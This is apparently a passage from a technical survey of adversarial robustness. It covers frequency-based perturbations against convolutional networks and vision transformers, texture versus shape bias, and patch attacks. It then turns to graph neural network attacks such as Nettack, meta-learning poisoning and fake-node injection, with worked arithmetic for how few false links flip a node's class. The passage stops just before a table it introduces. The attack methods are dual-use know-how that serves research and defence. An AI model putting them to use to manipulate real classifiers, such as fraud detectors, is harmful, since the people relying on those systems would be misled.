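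On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, successful perturbations also had higher frequencies against networks with small shared filters than against networks with full-width or unshared filters. There was no such difference on MNIST. Its digits are broad strokes on a plain background, and their fine detail does little to distinguish one digit from another. Small shared filters make a network more likely to learn useful fine patterns only if the images contain them.

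Ortega Caro and colleagues also try to prove that smaller filters shift a linear network's weights towards high frequencies, but their argument holds in general only for a single filter. The uncertainty principle limits how much of one filter's energy (the sum of its squared factors) can lie in a low band. They extend this to several layers by assuming that the low-frequency share of a stack of filters is at most the product of the individual shares, which isn't always true. The smoothing filter above has 94% of its energy at 8 cycles or below. Under that assumption, two in a row would have at most 89%, but they have 99%. The case for a high-frequency bias in deep networks therefore depends on the experiments.

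### Does fine detail make networks easier to fool?

Fine patterns in photographs can help predict the class even when people don't notice them. A network that relies on such patterns should be vulnerable to changes that people don't notice either. Ortega Caro and colleagues' findings fit this idea, since the perturbations needed to fool a ResNet became smaller and moved from low to high frequencies as it trained.

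Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, which reduced the networks' accuracy to 0.0%. Removing the higher frequencies from the attacked images restored it to about 40%. However, the attack was not designed to counter this filtering, and an attacker who expected it could put more of the change into the remaining frequencies.

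With the same limit of 8/255, Ortega Caro and colleagues' attack succeeded on every image against all four designs, including the fully connected networks that had missed the high-frequency signal. This suggests that fine detail is not the main cause, because if it were, networks that rely on it less should be much harder to fool.

Vision transformers allow a similar test with more accurate networks. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a ResNet of similar accuracy. The adversarial perturbations for the transformers had lower frequencies than those for the ResNet. Giving each image patch its own weights in the first layer, which removed one of the last shared filters, lowered the frequencies further. The attack still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images.

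In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) made ordinary adversarial perturbations for images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They changed each pixel by at most 0.01, about 2.5 brightness levels, and then kept only the high or only the low frequencies of each perturbation.

| Part of the perturbation added | Transformer (ViT-B/16) accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
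|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 77.6% |
| Low frequencies only | 55.8% | 59.0% |
| High frequencies only | 33.4% | 3.3% |
| All frequencies | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The transformer kept much higher accuracy under high-frequency perturbations, but the full perturbation fooled both networks. Adding convolutional layers in front of the transformer lowered its accuracy from 33.4% to 7.3% under high-frequency perturbations and raised it from 55.8% to 79.0% under low-frequency ones.

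Shao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that transformers are more robust. With a budget of 0.001 per pixel, the transformer kept 39.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and the ResNet 13.2%. But 0.001 is only a quarter of a brightness level, which is too small a change for an image file to store. At 0.005, just over one level, the transformer's accuracy was 0.6% and the ResNet's was 0.0%. A small transformer also had a higher certified accuracy than a ResNet-50 at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5, 39.7% compared with 26.8%, when each network had a denoiser in front of it and its predictions were averaged over noisy copies of the image.

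Standard gradient attacks mostly change high frequencies, and *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) suggests that this may make convolutional networks look worse in comparisons with transformers. When the paper's attack could alter frequencies directly, transformers were particularly vulnerable to shifts in the position of low-frequency stripes.

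Some measurements disagree about which frequencies adversarial perturbations use. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) used DeepFool and found that perturbations against a transformer spread over nearly the whole spectrum, while those against a ResNet-50 were concentrated at low frequencies. Caro and colleagues found the opposite ordering in a larger set of ImageNet models, where perturbations against convolutional networks had the highest frequencies. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation rather than the most damaging one within a fixed size limit, which may explain part of the difference.

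### Changing the frequencies without gaining robustness

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of cause and effect. It began with convolutional networks that were harder to fool because their training also rewarded similarity to activity in the human visual cortex. Across these networks and several controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of the perturbation between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band that people depend on to recognise objects. Robustness also rose with the share below 3.5 cycles and fell with the share between 56 and 112 cycles.

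They then trained ordinary networks to rely on these bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the stripes at all other frequencies, so that only the chosen band kept its useful information. The perturbations that fooled the networks shifted towards that band, as intended. But networks trained to rely on the band from 28 to 56 cycles became easier to fool, despite the correlation of 0.98. Training networks to rely on low frequencies made them only modestly harder to fool at best, even though it shifted the networks' frequencies much further than the brain-based training had.

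Shao, Ren and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like features, not the main source of robustness. They changed the training images and not the filters, so larger filters could still have a different effect. Still, their conclusion fits the evidence from transformers that a network's use of fine detail strongly affects which perturbations fool it but has much less effect on how large they must be.

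### Texture or local shape?

Researchers also disagree about what kind of image detail convolutional networks use. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while a ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time.

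This preference depended on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate under most kinds of noise and distortion, but these were not optimised to fool it.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the interpretation. They note that the textures in the mixed images also contained colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A preference between two conflicting cues also doesn't measure how much a network needs either cue in an ordinary image.

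Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time, either by smoothing away texture or by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, while a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shapes, such as parts of an object. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Texture smoothed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle |
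|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence. Networks of the same design relied more on texture in aerial images and more on colour in medical ones.

By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, so the 80% overstates how well the network would do with no texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which could cause errors by themselves. The results show that basic training produces a network that depends heavily on local structure, but they don't cleanly separate the effects of local shape and texture.

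Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both studies in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They object that a ratio of shape to texture answers hides how well a network recognises either. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture an image in the original test contained.

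In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so captures edges well. The new network classified images by shape more often and was more accurate under gradient attacks that changed each pixel by up to 1/255, although its accuracy on unchanged images fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. They didn't test larger changes, at which the advantage of transformers had almost disappeared.

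### Patch attacks

Local features also make convolutional networks vulnerable to patch attacks, in which the attacker can change a small region of the image in any way but can't change the rest. The patch may be easy to see, but the true label stays the same as long as the patch doesn't hide the object.

Small regions of an image can carry a lot of evidence about its class. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, which are ResNets modified to use only small windows of an image, without taking into account how distant parts fit together. A BagNet with windows of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, and one with windows of 33 by 33 pixels did for 86.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9%.

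Suppose a network scores every 9-by-9 window of a 224-by-224 image and averages the results. An attacker's 32-by-32-pixel patch covers 2% of the image and overlaps 1,600 of the 46,656 windows, or 3.4%. If the correct class leads by 1 in every window, the attacker must lower the lead in the overlapped windows to about −28 to bring the average to zero. With 33-by-33 windows, the same patch overlaps 11% of them, and the attacker only has to lower the lead there to −8.

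Averaging doesn't limit any single window's score, so a few extreme scores can outweigh all the others. If the network limited each window's lead to between −1 and 1, the patch could reduce the average lead only to 0.93 with the small windows and 0.78 with the larger ones. This protection depends on the windows being small, because in an ordinary deep network, units in the later layers take input from much of the image, so a single patch can affect most of the values that the network averages.

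## A graph network that classifies papers in a citation graph

Patch attacks can exploit the averaging in image networks. A graph convolutional network also averages, but over linked nodes, and an attacker may be able to choose which nodes are linked. Kipf and Welling's network sorts papers in the Cora citation graph into seven subjects, and a few false citations can change the subject it assigns to a paper without changing what the paper is about.

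### Words and links

In Cora, an attacker can edit a node's features by adding or removing words, or edit the graph's edges by adding or removing citation links. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change how a classifier labels another account, the target.

Both kinds of edit are discrete, since a word or link is either present or absent, and the budget is a number of edits. This makes gradients less reliable than they are for images, because a gradient measures the effect of a very weak link rather than a full one. Suppose a node averages its own score with its neighbours' scores, and it and its only neighbour both score +1. If the node gains a link to one that scores −1, the gradient predicts that the average will fall by 1, to zero. The real average is (1 + 1 −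 1)/3, or 0.33, because the link also increases the number of scores in the average. Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the true effects of link edits in a two-layer network and found that the gradient was often far off and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### How many hostile links change the answer

The same averaging rule shows how many links an attacker needs. Let every node score +1 or −1, and let a target and its $d$ neighbours all score +1. After $k$ new links to nodes that score −1, the average is

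$$\frac{d+1-k}{d+1+k}.$$

It turns negative once $k$ exceeds $d+1$. A node with one neighbour flips after 3 adversarial links, and one with 20 neighbours flips after 22, so having many neighbours seems to protect a node well.

But real scores can take values other than +1 and −1. If the hostile nodes score −4, each cancels four friendly ones, and 6 links are enough to flip the node with 20 neighbours. The attacker doesn't have to create such nodes, since a large graph probably already contains papers that are very typical of another subject.

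Deleting links is less useful to an attacker than adding them. In this example it can't flip the target's class, because the target's own score of +1 always remains. Where a target has neighbours of both kinds, deleting a link to one that scores +1 lowers the total by 1, as much as adding a link to a node that scores −1. But an attacker can delete only the links the target already has, and can add a link to whichever of thousands of papers lowers the total most.

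Kipf and Welling's network weights each score $s_j$ in the target's sum by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of links of the target and of node $j$, including self-links. The factor $1/\sqrt{d_i}$ is the same in every term, so the sign depends only on the sum of $s_j/\sqrt{d_j}$. A neighbour with few links therefore counts for more than one with many.

An attacker can flip the target with fewer links to obscure papers than to famous ones. Suppose the target's 20 friendly neighbours have three links each, and scores are again +1 and −1. The attacker needs 18 hostile links if each hostile paper has one other link, and 101 if each has 98 others.

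### Reaching a paper through its neighbours

With two layers, an attacker can also leave the target alone and connect its neighbours to hostile nodes.

Suppose a target has one neighbour, which has no other links, and both score +1. After two rounds of averaging, the target's value is the mean of its own first-round value, which stays at 1, and its neighbour's. If the attacker links hostile nodes that score −1 to the neighbour, the neighbour's first-round value always stays above −1, so the target's final value stays positive however many links the attacker adds. If the hostile nodes score −4, two links to the neighbour are enough. The neighbour's first-round value becomes (1 + 1 − 4 − 4)/4 = −1.5, and the target ends at −0.25. A direct attack on the target would need one link.

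Changes to words spread in the same way, but their effect weakens with distance. In the earlier example, the target paper's only citation link is to a paper with seven links. Without the ReLU, the target's own words have a weight of 0.31 after two layers, and its neighbour's words have a weight of 0.16. The words of another paper that links only to this neighbour have a weight of 0.06, so changing a word there has a fifth of the effect of changing the same word in the target.

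### The 2018 attack

Zügner and colleagues turned these ideas into an attack called Nettack. It uses a simplified substitute for the real network, without the ReLU between the two layers. The two weight matrices then merge into one, and the class scores are

$$\hat A^2 X W.$$

After training this substitute on the original graph, Nettack tries every permitted edit and calculates how much each one would raise the score of the best wrong class relative to that of the right one. It makes the most damaging edit and repeats until the budget runs out. The search is fast because adding or removing a link changes the degrees of only two nodes, so a short formula gives the exact new values of $\hat A^2$.

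The budget was the target's number of links plus two. By coincidence or not, this is exactly the number of hostile links that flips a node in the averaging example with scores of +1 and −1. Two further rules were meant to keep the edits from standing out:

- The numbers of links per node had to follow almost the same power law as before. The statistical test was so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail it 95% of the time.
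- The attacker could add a word to a paper only if it often occurred alongside words already there. Without this rule, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

These rules preserve the graph's overall appearance more than the target paper's. A paper with one link could end up with four, which might seem odd to anyone who looked at it.

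Zügner and colleagues ran the experiment on two citation graphs, Citeseer and Cora-ML (a version of Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links), and on a graph of political blogs. For each of five random splits, they chose 40 targets that the substitute had classified correctly. They edited the graph for each target and retrained a graph convolutional network on it, so the main figures are for poisoning. Direct attacks were also extremely successful when the trained weights were left unchanged.

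| Share of targets classified correctly | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Gradient attack on the target | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack on the target | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Nettack through five neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |

On the citation graphs, random links to papers in other classes did far less damage than carefully chosen links. Calculating the exact effect of each edit instead of using gradients made little difference on these graphs but a large difference on the blog graph. Indirect attacks were much weaker on every graph.

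Nettack often succeeded without using its full budget. The substitute misclassified a typical Cora-ML target after about three edits when the attack could change both words and links. Editing links alone was more effective than editing words alone, probably because a new link brings in all of another paper's words. *GJDNet* (2026) also found that the accuracy of an ordinary graph convolutional network on Cora drops sharply after more than two Nettack edits.

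The attack was almost as effective on nodes with many links. Among nodes with one to five links, 0.3% of classifications were still correct after the attack, compared with 5% among nodes with more than 100 links. But the edit budget grew with the number of links, so an attack on a node in the second group could use more than 100 edits.

The attacker didn't need to see the whole graph. A direct attack with Nettack still did considerable damage when the attacker could see only the 10% of Cora-ML nearest the target, whereas an indirect attack required about 75%. Nettack is still a standard test, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) compares it with other attacks.

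### Why attacks link unlike papers

About 80% of the links in Cora join papers on the same subject, a property called homophily. A network trained on such a graph learns to treat a paper's neighbours as evidence of its subject, so a false link to a paper on another subject counts as evidence for the wrong subject.

In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified two-layer network without a ReLU, on graphs where every node has the same share of neighbours from its own class. They proved that if the graph is homophilous, an edit can harm the target only by adding a link to a node of another class or removing a link to a node of its own class. They also proved that editing the target's own links does more damage than editing links further away.

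Nettack's edits are consistent with the theorem. When Zhu and colleagues limited it to one edit per target on Cora, 149 of the 150 effective attacks added a link to a paper from another class. The other attack removed a link to a paper from the same class.

*Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (Goel, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) tested graph networks that find groups of closely connected nodes against random changes, targeted edits and Nettack. The networks lost less accuracy when the groups were well separated. This fits the averaging example, because it takes more hostile links to flip the label of a node that has more neighbours of its own kind.

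In graphs where neighbours usually belong to different classes, such as a food web that links predators to their prey, linking a target to a node of its own class can do more harm than linking it to a node of another class. Suppose there are five equally common classes, no node has a neighbour of its own class, and an attacker considers linking the target to a node with 20 neighbours. The first round averages that node with its neighbours. If the node belongs to the target's class, it is the only one of the 21 nodes in the average that does. If it belongs to another class, about 5 of the 21 belong to the target's class. The link to a node of the target's own class therefore brings in less evidence for that class.

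The usual pattern returns when the helper has few neighbours. For example, a helper with one neighbour gets half of its average from the target's class if it belongs to that class, but only an expected eighth if it belongs to another.

Zhu and colleagues worked out when the reversal happens in their simplified network. The target and the helper must both have enough neighbours, because the helper's own features also reach the target directly in the first round. With five classes and a target with 10 neighbours, the helper needs at least 7 neighbours. If the helper has 20, the reversal happens only if fewer than 8.4% of the graph's links join nodes of the same class.

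These conditions are so narrow that the reversal may rarely matter. On a Facebook graph and a patent graph where neighbours often belong to different classes, nearly all the helpers that Nettack chose had one or two links, and none had more than five. Every effective attack joined nodes that the network had assigned to different classes. Their true classes differed in only 50% of cases on the Facebook graph and 65% on the patent graph, because the network had misclassified some of the helpers.

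### Which edge changes move the output most

Nettack looks for the worst edits for one target. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead calculated how much a set of edge edits changes the outputs of all nodes on average, given how the nodes' features vary together. For a single layer that adds up the neighbours' features, the expected squared change is exactly

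$$\sum_{\{u,v\}} (K_{uu}+K_{vv}) \;+\; 2\sum_{\{u,v\},\{u,v'\}} \sigma_{uv}\,\sigma_{uv'}\,K_{vv'}.$$

The first sum runs over the edited links, and the second over pairs of edited links that share a node $u$. $K_{vv'}$ is the average product of the features at $v$ and $v'$, and $\sigma$ is $+1$ for an added link and $-1$ for a deleted one.

For example, suppose every node has a feature of +1 or −1. Adding two links between four different nodes changes each node's sum by 1, for a total squared change of 4. If the two links instead join one target to two nodes that both score −1, the target's sum changes by 2 and each of the other sums by 1, for a total of 6. Concentrating similar edits on one node is therefore more effective than scattering them. The effects of adding a link to a −1 node and deleting one to a +1 node also add up, because both lower the target's sum. This explains an older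 rule of thumb for attacks, to connect nodes from different groups and disconnect nodes from the same group.

For a graph network with several layers, Zhang and colleagues could prove only an upper limit on the change, and this limit contains the product of the layers' norms. As in a fully connected network, that product can make the limit much larger than the real change.

They then searched for the 1,000 edge edits on Cora that would maximise the expected change, without using the labels and with the trained weights fixed. The accuracy of a graph convolutional network fell from 80.1% to 77.9%, hardly lower than the 78.3% after 1,000 random edits. This is consistent with Nettack's success, because the 1,000 edits were not aimed at changing particular predictions, and a large change in the output changes the predicted class only if it is towards another class. A network that adds up the features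 of each node's neighbours without dividing by their number fell much further, from 74.9% to 56.7%, compared with 71.8% after random edits.

Normalisation limits changes to features more than changes to links. Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, use the fact that the norm of $\hat A$ is at most 1 for every graph. Message passing therefore can't increase the overall norm of the feature matrix, so a change to the features can grow only through the weight matrices. Its effect on the scores is at most its size times the product of the weight matrices' norms. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, accordingly links robustness against feature edits to orthonormal weight matrices, whose norm is 1.

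An edge edit changes $\hat A$. The first layer then changes by $(\hat A' - \hat A)XW$, where $\hat A'$ is the matrix for the edited graph, and the size of this change depends on the features already in the graph. A single false link can therefore carry a strong signal from another paper even if the attacker changes none of the words. Liang and colleagues allow the attacker to choose any set of links, but they study how well robustness on training graphs carries over to new graphs. This requires knowing how sensitive the scores are to small changes in the weights, which doesn't show how many false links a trained network can withstand.

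### Sum, mean, maximum and attention

Graph networks differ in how they combine the features of neighbouring nodes. The table applies three rules to one feature, which is evidence for the wrong class. Its value is 0 at the target and its friendly neighbours and 4 at each hostile node. All three rules include the target's own value.

| Rule | 1 neighbour, 1 hostile link | 20 neighbours, 1 hostile link | 20 neighbours, 6 hostile links |
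|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.33 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the network averages over a paper's neighbours, the others dilute a hostile one. If it sums them, there is no dilution and the total can grow without limit. If it takes the maximum, a single hostile link has its full effect however many friendly neighbours there are, but more links of the same kind add nothing. The malware detector MalSets also used a maximum, but it resisted additions only because its weights could not be negative. The three rules can't be ranked from these figures alone, because training can adapt the weights to the scale of each rule's output.

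Attention gives each neighbour a weight that the network calculates from the features of both nodes. In principle, the network could learn to ignore neighbours that don't fit, but it could also give a hostile node a much larger weight than a plain mean would. If a node that scores −4 receives half the total weight, it outweighs any number of neighbours that score +1.

Zhu and colleagues compared a graph convolutional network, a graph attention network (GAT) and GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from the mean of its neighbours' features. They let the Nettack attack change up to as many links as each target node had, then retrained the networks.

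| Network | Cora, no attack | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, no attack | Citeseer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional | 82.8% | 18.3% | 72.8% | 20.6% |
| Attention (GAT) | 84.4% | 13.9% | 70.0% | 8.9% |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2% | 36.7% | 70.6% | 31.7% |

Attention gave no protection. GraphSAGE did better, though still badly, and the averaging example suggests why. If the target's own score always has half of the total weight and the mean of its neighbours' scores has the other half, an attacker facing 20 friendly neighbours needs 14 links to nodes that score −4, instead of 6. Zhu and colleagues proved that a harmful edit to a homophilous graph always does less damage in their simplified network when a node's own features get more weight than they would under plain averaging. GraphSAGE may also have done better partly because Nettack designed the edits for a substitute that resembles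 the graph convolutional network more closely than it resembles GraphSAGE.

### What exact verification proves

Researchers have also built programs that check whether any permitted edit would change a prediction. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) shows that this problem is NP-complete even for a fixed network, so no known method is fast in every case.

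Their program, Roblight, starts by treating every link the attacker may change as undecided. It calculates the lowest and highest values each node could take in each layer. If the correct class scores highest throughout this range, the prediction is safe. If the program finds a permitted graph on which the network predicts another class, it has found an attack. Otherwise, it picks an undecided link, usually one close to the target, and considers the graphs with and without that link separately.

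Limiting the number of edits narrows these ranges. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives an example with one fixed neighbour, two the attacker can remove and two the attacker can add. A simple method that ignores this limit puts the mean between −1.67 and 3.33. With only one edit allowed, the true range is 0.5 to 3.25.

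Lu and colleagues calculated how many deletions each paper in Cora could withstand in four-layer networks. Each link carried information in only one direction, and the weights stayed fixed.

| Rule | One deletion changes the answer | No deletions change the answer | Search ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 580 papers | 1,447 | 17 |
| Maximum | 529 papers | 1,520 | 18 |
| Mean | 535 papers | 1,422 | 2 |

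Removing a single link was enough to fool the network for about a fifth of the 2,708 papers, and the choice of rule made little difference. More than half of the papers were completely safe from deletions. They received information from only two others on average, so many had few links to lose.

Liu and colleagues found a clearer difference on other data, where networks that used a mean were more vulnerable than those that used a sum or a maximum. Their tests included three-layer networks, and graphs of fraudulent users and of molecules. In a graph built from Amazon data, one feature is username length, which a fraudster can easily choose. Varying it between 1 and 10 changed the mean-based network's answer for 29.1% of the users tested.

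These proofs are much more limited for added links, which are Nettack's main method of attack. An attacker could delete any of Cora's 5,429 links, but could add links between more than 7 million ordered pairs of papers. Liu and colleagues can verify additions, but only from a list of candidate links chosen in advance, and the computation required increases quickly as the list grows.

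## Edited training graphs, added nodes and changes that alter the true label

The exact proofs for Cora keep the network's weights fixed, but a graph network often trains on the same graph that it later classifies, as Kipf and Welling's does. In this setting, known as transductive learning, a false citation added before training poisons the weights that the network learns. The citation is also still in the graph when the network makes its predictions, so it misleads the network as an evasion attack would.

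### Poisoning the whole graph

Nettack edits the graph to change the prediction for one paper. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, instead tried to lower accuracy across the whole graph. The attacker has to judge each edit by its effect after training, which puts one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{\hat G}\ \mathcal L_{\text{attack}}\bigl(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\bigl(f_\theta(\hat G)\bigr).$$

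The inner problem is to train the network on an edited graph $\hat G$. The outer problem is to find the permitted graph that leaves the trained network with the highest loss. Trying every combination of edits is impractical, because Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of papers and therefore almost 8 trillion ways to choose just two edits.

The attack therefore makes one edit at a time:

1. It trains a simplified network, the same substitute that Nettack uses, for 100 steps of gradient descent.
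2. It calculates the loss on the unlabelled papers. The attacker doesn't know their true subjects, so predictions from a network trained on the original graph stand in for them.
3. It differentiates this loss with respect to every possible link, working back through all 100 training steps. The result estimates how much each edit would raise the loss after retraining.
4. It makes the edit with the highest estimate and starts again, until the budget runs out.

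The table shows the error of a graph convolutional network retrained on the edited graph. The random edits in the last column use the true label of every node to remove links within a class and add links between classes.

| Graph | No attack | 1% of links | 5% of links | 10% of links | Random edits, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6% | 17.0% | 24.5% | 34.5% | 18.0% |
| Citeseer | 28.5% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 38.6% | 28.9% |
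| Political blogs | 6.4% | 11.4% | 22.5% | 26.1% | 11.2% |

On Cora-ML, 399 edits, equal to 5% of the links, caused about 200 extra errors, or one for every two edits, while the random edits caused one for every eleven. On Citeseer, the same percentage of edits made the network less accurate than a classifier that ignored the links.

Most of the chosen edits (71%) linked papers on different subjects, as Nettack's edits do. But this can't fully explain the damage, since the random edits follow the same principle. Zügner and Günnemann found that the chosen edits tended only slightly to involve papers that were far apart in the graph and had few links, and they don't explain what makes the chosen links so harmful.

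Almost all of the damage came from training on the edited graph, not from classifying papers on it. After the attack had changed 25% of the links, a network with weights trained on the original graph still classified 83% of papers correctly on the edited one, compared with 85% before. A network with weights trained on the edited graph classified only about half correctly, even on the original graph. Removing the false citations after training would therefore not repair the network.

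### Adding new nodes

Changing existing links or features may require breaking into other people's accounts, but anyone can register a new account. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, therefore added fake nodes and left the existing nodes' features and the links among them unchanged. In a citation graph, these would be fake papers. A graph convolutional network treats a citation as a link in both directions, so a fake paper can influence every paper it cites.

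The fake papers start with no words or links, and at each step the attack adds the word and the link with the largest gradients. In the main experiment on Cora, 68 fake papers with about 10 links each reduced accuracy on 100 chosen papers from over 80% to less than 10%. This is unsurprising given the averaging example, in which a paper with four friendly neighbours flips after six hostile links. If all the roughly 680 links went to the chosen papers, each would gain almost seven.

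Results were similar when Wang and colleagues retrained the network on the enlarged graph. The fake papers didn't have to corrupt the weights to fool the network, unlike Zügner and Günnemann's edits. A second version of the attack also trained a detector of fake papers and chose words that would fool it. In one test on Cora, this lowered a separate classifier's F1 score for spotting fake papers from 0.73 to 0.35, while the attack stayed about as effective.

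Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, add nodes only after training and need no gradients. Their attacker looks once at the network's outputs for all nodes, then links new nodes to existing ones with fractional weights. The new nodes don't need any features, because they can act as relays. In a two-layer network without a ReLU, the first layer collects a weighted sum of the existing nodes' features in each new node, and the second layer sends it back. If $V$ holds the weights of the new links, with one row per existing node, the outputs change by

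$$V V^\top X W.$$

Kohli and Sikdar proved which link weights make this change largest when the sum of their squares is limited. Each existing node's link weight should be proportional to its entry in the leading eigenvector of $XW(XW)^\top$, a matrix that compares the nodes with one another. An attacker who doesn't know $W$ can use the network's outputs in place of $XW$.

The attack assumes that the network accepts any table of links without checking that every entry is 0 or 1. Popular software libraries often work this way, even though a citation either exists or doesn't. Fractional weights also let the attacker add far more links within the same budget. With 135 new nodes on Cora, 5% of the graph, the budget would allow 625 ordinary links. Spread evenly over every pair of a new node and an existing paper, it allows about 366,000 links of weight 0.04. Their total weight is about 15,000,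 almost three times that of Cora's genuine links.

A graph convolutional network without the ReLU started at 86.9% accuracy on Cora. It lost 0.7 percentage points with 27 new nodes and 41.6 points with 135. When the links of 135 new nodes had random weights, it lost 33.3 points, more than under any of the four earlier injection attacks in the comparison. Most of the damage therefore came from being able to add fractional links at all, and much less came from the eigenvector.

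GraphSAGE lost only 3.1 points of accuracy, because it divides the sum over a node's neighbours by the total weight of the links. When Kohli and Sikdar removed this division, it lost 49.3 points. But averaging did not protect reliably, since new nodes with random features of a suitable size lowered the ordinary GraphSAGE's accuracy by 54.5 points. A filter that deleted links between papers with few words in common worked better with the network without the ReLU, cutting the loss to 0.4 points but also lowering accuracy on the unattacked graph by 3.4 points.

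### Large graphs and their budgets

Zügner and Günnemann's attack needs a derivative for every pair of nodes, which limits it to about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, so a citation graph with 169,000 papers has about 14 billion pairs. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) shows that an attacker can find harmful links without testing every possible one, by calculating derivatives for a random block of pairs and drawing new pairs as the attack proceeds.

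*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) applied this method to the graph of 169,000 papers in blocks of 1 million pairs, or 0.007% of the total. That was enough to make a network with a built-in defence slightly less accurate than an undefended one under attack.

Experimenters usually set the budget for a whole graph as a percentage of its links, so the number of edits grows with the graph. Five per cent is 263 edits on Cora and 2,216 on PubMed, a graph of 19,717 medical papers. On a Reddit graph with 11.6 million links, it would be about 580,000. The attacker can usually make these edits anywhere in the graph, so 263 edits on Cora could add six false links to each of 43 papers.

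Attacks that change the same percentage of a graph can also differ in strength between graphs. Kohli and Sikdar's network lost 0.7 points on Cora but 6.3 points on PubMed after an attack added 1% more nodes.

The budget for attacking a single target doesn't have to grow with the graph. When Wang and colleagues tested attacks on the Reddit graph, changing existing links lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy on single targets only from 98% to 95%, but adding fake nodes lowered it to 7%. They attribute the difference to Reddit's continuous features, which make it easier for a fake node to pass unfamiliar values to its target.

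### When an edit changes the right answer

For images, a small norm is a reasonable substitute for "looks the same", but nobody can look at a large graph and judge whether a node still belongs to its class. Most nodes also have few links, so a handful of edits can replace a node's whole neighbourhood. Nettack's rule about the number of links per node doesn't solve this. Repeatedly swapping the ends of two randomly chosen links could leave nothing of the original graph without changing how many links any node has.

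In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied the problem on synthetic graphs, for which they could calculate the best possible answer. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of being linked if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they weren't, which roughly matches the numbers of same-class and different-class links per paper in Cora. Each node also had 21 features, scattered around the average for its class, and the two averages were $K$ standard deviations apart. The networks had to classify newly added nodes.

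The best possible classifier knows these probabilities and the class of every existing node. A link to one class multiplies the odds of that class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2, while missing links hardly matter. If a new node has $a$ links to its own class and $b$ to the other, the logarithm of the odds for its own class is about

$$(a-b)\ln 4.2 + \text{evidence from the features},$$

and the evidence from the features averages $K^2/2$. At $K=1$, this is worth about a third of a link, so the best answer usually changes once false links outnumber genuine ones. At $K=5$, it is worth almost nine links.

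The last three columns of the table show how often the best answer changed after Gosch and colleagues linked a node to nodes of the other class.

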